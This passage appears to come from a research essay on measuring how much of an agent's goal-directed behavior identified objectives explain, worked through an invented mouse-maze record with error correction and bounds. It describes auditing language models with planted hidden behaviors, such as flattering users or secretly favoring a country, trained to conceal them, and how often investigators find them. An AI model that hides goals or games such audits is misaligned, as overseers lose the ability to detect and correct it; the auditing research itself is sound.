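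That is hard to guarantee, because people tend to test for the goals they already suspect. Researchers who know about the cheese will move it, but may never think to move the water. They can reduce this bias by making many random changes or, as Amin and Singh do, by choosing environments that rule out as many possible goals as they can. It would also help if a separate team designed the behavioral test without knowing which objectives the first team had found. To check the test, researchers could train networks to pursue two known goals, conceal one from the team looking for objectives, and see whether the reported coverage falls below 100%.

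## How the choice of definition changes the coverage figure

The following record is invented, so there is no doubt about the reason for each decision. A mouse makes 1,000 decisions in a series of mazes:

- In 400, it heads for the cheese, and it stops doing so once the cheese loses its value.
- In 250, it heads for the cheese out of habit, and it continues after the cheese loses its value.
- In 150, it heads for a key, and it stops once the key loses its value.
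- In 100, it follows walls.
- In 100, it moves at random.

Researchers have identified the objective "reach the cheese" but not the objective involving the key. The last column of the table gives the coverage they would report if they later identified that one too.

| Counted behavior | Decisions explained by the cheese | Decisions counted | Coverage | Coverage once the key is found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
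| All decisions | 650 | 1,000 | 65% | 80% |
| Decisions that some rule could predict | 650 | 900 | 72% | 89% |
| Decisions that some goal predicts | 650 | 800 | 81% | 100% |
| Decisions that respond to devaluation | 400 | 550 | 73% | 100% |
| Decisions aimed at the cheese | 650 | 650 | 100% | 100% |

The last column helps check each definition. Coverage should be 100% once researchers have found every goal the mouse has, and lower before that. Only the definitions based on prediction by a goal and on devaluation meet both conditions here. Dividing by all decisions gives 80% even after every goal has been found, and dividing by decisions aimed at the cheese gives 100% whether or not researchers have identified the key as a goal.

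### What moves each figure

A stricter definition of goal-directed behavior excludes more decisions, which raises coverage if the objective explains a smaller share of the excluded decisions than of the rest, and lowers it if the objective explains a larger share. The cheese objective explains none of the random or wall-following decisions, so excluding them raises coverage from 65% to 81%. It explains all 250 habitual decisions, so excluding those as well lowers coverage to 73%.

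The gap between 81% and 73% exists only because the mouse formed habits for the cheese and none for the key. If it had formed key habits at the same rate, it would have about 94 of them, and the definition based on prediction would also give 73% (650 ÷ 894). In practice, the goal that training rewarded most probably has the most habits around it and is the easiest to identify. If so, counting behavior as goal-directed whenever a goal predicts it will tend to overstate the coverage of identified goals.

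Comparing goals with fixed rules can give either figure, depending on which rules are listed. If the list contains only "follow the wall", the habits still count as goal-directed and coverage is 81%. If it also contains rules that predict all the habitual decisions better than the goal does, coverage is 73%. If it contains such rules for only half of the habits, coverage is 525 ÷ 675, or 78%.

Coverage also depends on how mistakes are counted. If the 100 random decisions were slips by a mouse trying to reach the cheese, they would belong in both the numerator and the denominator, and coverage under the devaluation definition would be 500 ÷ 650, or 77%.

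A real record wouldn't show the reason for each decision, and counting moves toward the cheese would give another figure. If every decision is a choice between two exits, and the other 350 decisions have nothing to do with the cheese, about half of them will lead toward it by accident, bringing the count to 825 out of 1,000, or 83%. A coin flip would get 500 right. Predicting moves toward the cheese gets 325 more right, out of a possible 500, which is 65% again. Completeness, the measure Fudenberg and colleagues use, also allows for the random moves. The best possible rule would get 950 right, 450 more than chance, and 325 ÷ 450 is 72%.

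### Using the same filter above and below the line

Suppose one team counts all 650 moves toward the cheese as explained, while another uses devaluation and counts 550 decisions as goal-directed. Dividing the first count by the second gives an impossible coverage of 118%, because the numerator includes 250 habitual moves that the denominator excludes.

Public health officials run into the same problem. *Conference Report on the 2025 Annual Review of the Essential Programme* (Mulumba, Mboussou and colleagues, 2026) describes official records from the Democratic Republic of the Congo that put 2025 coverage of the first dose of a childhood vaccine at 105%. The main reason is that the number of children is extrapolated from a 1984 census. Figures above 100% are most common in districts that took in displaced people, presumably because clinics there vaccinate children who are missing from the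 district's population estimate.

The official figure for the third dose was 99%, which looks plausible but is probably just as wrong, since the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF estimated 65% for the year before. A mismatched coverage figure for an AI system can also look plausible. If the mouse had made only 100 habitual decisions toward the cheese, the two teams would have reported 500 ÷ 550, or 91%, and nobody would have had reason to doubt it.

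Researchers should first decide which decisions count as goal-directed, then check which of those the objective explains. This keeps the numerator from exceeding the denominator, because every decision in the numerator is also in the denominator.

### How errors in the test change coverage

So far, the 73% figure assumes that devaluation classifies every decision correctly. As with the mouse that sought cheese and water, missed decisions distort coverage only if the test misses a larger share for one goal than for another. If a test detects a share *c* of the cheese decisions and a share *k* of the key decisions, then

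coverage = 400*c* ÷ (400*c* + 150*k*)

| Goal-directed decisions the test misses | Cheese decisions found | Key decisions found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 150 | 73% |
| 60% of both kinds | 160 | 60 | 73% |
| 60% of key decisions only | 400 | 60 | 87% |
| 60% of cheese decisions only | 160 | 150 | 52% |
| All key decisions | 400 | 0 | 100% |

The last row is what researchers will find if they devalue only the cheese because nobody suspects that the key matters.

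Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether a test is good enough. A test that misses 60% of the key decisions and makes no other errors misclassifies only 90 of the 1,000 decisions, so it is 91% accurate, but its coverage figure is 14 points too high. A test that misses 60% of both kinds of decision makes 330 errors and is only 67% accurate, yet its coverage figure is correct.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) found a similar problem in a study of how often language models make unsupported claims about things that don't exist, such as invented films. An automatic scorer did well overall, with 0.916 on a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1. But the share of harmless answers it wrongly flagged ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. Each of those rates comes from only 48 answers, so chance could account for the differences. In a larger,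 more convincing check on 300 matched cases, the gap between two of the prompts was 9.3 percentage points according to the scorer, but 2.3 according to a separate language model, which is not clearly different from zero. The second model's ratings could also be wrong.

Tests can also count decisions that aren't goal-directed. If 20% of the habits pass, the test adds 50 explained decisions and coverage rises to 450 ÷ 600, or 75%. If 20% of the wall-following and random decisions pass instead, the test adds 40 unexplained decisions and coverage falls to 400 ÷ 590, or 68%. If both happen, the errors partly cancel and coverage is 70%.

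### Correcting for known errors

If researchers know a test's error rates, they can correct for them. Epidemiologists use a formula that Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Sensitivity* is the share of real cases that a test detects, and *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it correctly rejects. In one example, 12 of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969, the corrected prevalence is 2.4%. When real cases are rare, many positives are false even if the test is highly specific.

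The same formula works for the mouse if researchers apply it to each goal separately. Suppose the test detects 80% of the goal-directed decisions toward the cheese but only 40% of those toward the key, and wrongly flags 10% of habits. It will flag 345 of the 650 decisions toward the cheese and 60 of the 150 toward the key, so uncorrected coverage is 345 ÷ 405, or 85%. With the right error rates for each goal, the formula recovers the true counts of 400 and 150, and coverage is 400 ÷ 550, or 73%. If researchers use the cheese's error rates for both goals, they get counts of 400 and 64 and coverage of 86%, which is slightly further from the true figure than the uncorrected 85%.

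Error rates are estimates, and the correction magnifies their uncertainty. The specificity in the HIV example comes from only 32 women, and the corrected figure of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Crayton corrected an 11.3-point gap between two prompts to 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from −14.6 to 19.7. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same formula when language models grade other models' answers, and proposes a way to choose the graded examples that narrows the interval.

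Researchers can't measure a test's sensitivity to a goal they don't know about, so they can only assume a range for it. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) explains that limits on a test's sensitivity and specificity imply limits on the share it measures. If the test finds all 400 cheese decisions and 60 that serve other goals, and researchers assume it detects at least 40% of the decisions that serve other goals, there are between 60 and 150 such decisions. Coverage is then between 73% and 87%.

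### Bounds for doubtful decisions

Even when researchers know exactly what the mouse did, they sometimes can't tell whether the behavior was goal-directed. Following walls might be a routine, or it might serve a goal, such as staying out of the open. Researchers who can't decide can calculate coverage twice, once counting the behavior as goal-directed and once not.

If *E* is the number of counted decisions that the objective explains, *U* is the number it doesn't explain, and *D* is the number of doubtful decisions, which the objective doesn't explain either, then

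E ÷ (E + U + D) ≤ coverage ≤ E ÷ (E + U)

For the mouse, the lower limit is 400 ÷ 650, or 62%, and the upper limit is 400 ÷ 550, or 73%. This range includes cases where only some of the wall-following is goal-directed. For example, if half of it is, coverage is 400 ÷ 600, or 67%.

The range is wider if the mouse might be following walls to search for the cheese, because the doubtful decisions could then be explained as well. The upper limit becomes (E + D) ÷ (E + U + D), which is 500 ÷ 650, or 77%. The gap between the limits is 100 ÷ 650, or about 15 points, which is the doubtful decisions' share of the larger denominator. This matches a result in *partial identification*, a branch of statistics for calculating ranges from incomplete data. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), if researchers assume nothing about missing data, the range for a proportion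 is as wide as the share of data missing.

Making no assumptions about doubtful decisions is safe but often uninformative. If researchers are sure only of the 400 cheese decisions and treat the other 600 as doubtful, coverage could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. If they assume the doubtful decisions are like the ones they have already classified, they get a single figure, but it may be hard to defend. For most studies, the best compromise is probably to state a few assumptions and report a moderately wide range.

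More data wouldn't narrow the range from 62% to 73% if the mouse still followed walls as often. It would reduce the margin of error around each figure. With 550 counted decisions, the usual 95% margin for 73% is about 4 points if the decisions are independent, and ten times as many decisions would shrink it to little more than 1 point. An experiment that devalued open space or blocked the walls might settle whether the wall-following serves a goal, but no experiment can settle a doubt about what "goal-directed" means.

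*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) deals with doubt of this second kind in research that sorts texts into categories. When a text is ambiguous, it treats the correct label as undefined and reports every result that some defensible set of labels would produce. Researchers could do the same with coverage, as long as they explain which classifications they consider defensible. Otherwise they could narrow the range of coverage figures by calling inconvenient classifications indefensible.

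### What a coverage report should state

A report should state its definition of goal-directed behavior and show that researchers chose it before they measured coverage. Otherwise, a team that wants a high figure could look at the mouse data and then choose the definition that gives 81% over the one that gives 65%, since both are defensible.

Researchers who fix the definition in advance can still change it later, but readers can see when they do. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues registered their plan before testing whether people would stop working for a reward that had started to cost them money. They predicted that everyone would fall into one goal-directed group. The data fitted two groups better, and they reported that the prediction had failed. Following a rule in the plan, they also excluded 16 of 123 participants for not having learned which picture earned which reward.

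Because the exclusions were reported, readers can check how much they matter. The 66% who clearly adjusted their behavior were 71 of the 107 people who remained. If none of the 16 excluded people would have adjusted, including them would make the figure 71 ÷ 123, or 58%. If all of them would have, it would be 87 ÷ 123, or 71%. A coverage report should allow the same calculation by giving the number of decisions in each excluded group and the reason for excluding it.

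Reports should also give coverage for several denominators. Since 2015, WHO has similarly recommended that vaccination estimates compare a country's usual estimate of the number of children with two or more alternatives, according to Karanja-Chege, Agweyu and colleagues (2025) in *Addressing the challenges of estimating the target population*. When Karanja-Chege and colleagues did this for Kenya, two of the methods differed by 18% on average. One used the number of first doses given as the number of children, which leaves out every child who was never vaccinated. A coverage figure has the same flaw if its denominator contains only behavior that known objectives explain.

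A good report on the mouse would state that the cheese objective explains 400 of the 550 decisions that respond to devaluation (73%), 650 of the 800 that some goal predicts (81%), and 650 of all 1,000 (65%). It would give a range of 62% to 73% to reflect doubt about the wall-following, and describe the 450 decisions that the devaluation definition leaves out. It would also state which outcomes the researchers devalued and how often the test misses decisions of a known kind. If some decisions matter far more than others, the report should also include a weighted figure.

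Describing the excluded behavior matters because it can still do harm. A habit of deleting old files is just as destructive if it doesn't respond to devaluation. Readers who care about everything a system might do will want the figure for all decisions, while those who want to know whether it has undiscovered goals will care more about the 150 decisions that the cheese doesn't explain.

### Calibrating a definition on agents with planted goals

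To learn a test's error rates, researchers need agents whose goals and habits they already know. The closest existing resource is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 56 language models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or secretly favoring one country, and was further trained not to admit it. Another language model, the investigator, questions each one and then makes ten guesses about what was planted. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs when the investigator used only ordinary conversation, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool, which generates many varied texts for the tested model to continue.

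The investigator's success rate varied greatly between behaviors, which distorts coverage. In ordinary conversation, it found the behavior labeled "Animal Welfare" in 60 of 64 runs but "Defer To Users" in only 17 of 64. When it could also read summaries of conversations from an automated auditing program called Petri, it found "Animal Welfare" in 37 runs and "Defer To Users" in 41.

As a rough illustration, suppose a test detected the mouse's cheese decisions as often as the investigator found "Animal Welfare", and the key decisions as often as the investigator found "Defer To Users". Measured coverage would be 90% with the rates for ordinary conversation and 71% with the rates for Petri, although the true figure is 73% in both cases. A real test could do better or worse, because these rates are for finding a behavior in a whole model, not for classifying single decisions.

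*AuditBench* isn't enough on its own to calibrate a definition of goal-directed behavior, because nobody has labeled its behaviors as goals or habits. A model might flatter users to win their approval, or because training made flattery its automatic response to a question. Researchers would have to plant both goals and habits themselves. To plant a goal in the mouse, they could vary where the cheese is and signal whether it currently earns a reward, so that the mouse does well only if it takes the cheese's value into account. To plant a habit, they could train it to turn right whenever it sees a red wall, whatever lies beyond. A second team would then apply the definition without knowing which decisions came from the goal and which from the habit.

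The labels would still be uncertain because the mouse might learn a separate response to each signal, so the researchers would have to test it with new signals and mazes. They could instead write a program that plans at some forks and follows a fixed rule at others. Every label would then be certain, but a definition that works on such a program might fail on a trained network.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends checking a planted behavior both with and without its trigger. For the habit, that means also testing the mouse at forks without a red wall, since it may have learned to turn right everywhere. It also helps to compare the mouse with an identical copy that hasn't had the special training, the baseline Schulz and Scheuber use for changes in a machine's behavior. If the copy turns right at red walls just as often, the training didn't create the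 habit.

Researchers should also vary the mixture of goals and habits, because a poor definition can give the right answer by accident. In the invented record, dividing by all predictable decisions gives 72%, almost the same as the 73% from devaluation. If the 250 habitual decisions followed walls instead of heading for the cheese, devaluation would still give 400 ÷ 550, or 73%, but dividing by all predictable decisions would give 400 ÷ 900, or 44%. With only the original mixture, the two definitions would have seemed equally good.

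Error rates from planted cases may not carry over to ordinary models, because the way researchers plant a behavior affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, models that learned their behavior from documents describing it were easier to investigate than models that learned it from example conversations. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models from *Pando* to follow the same hidden rules, using a method that damaged their general abilities less. One interpretability tool, which reads off the words a model's internal activity favors partway through processing, tended to improve most at recovering the rule in the models whose abilities had improved most. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that damage to a model can make a tool look worse than it is. Planting can also make a tool look better than it is, because narrow training sometimes leaves obvious traces of the planted behavior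 in a model's activity.

Until researchers know which effect is larger, they could plant each goal in several ways and use the whole range of error rates they find. For example, a test might detect between 40% and 100% of the decisions that served a planted second goal, depending on the training method. An uncorrected coverage figure of 87% for the mouse would then become a range from 73% to 87%.
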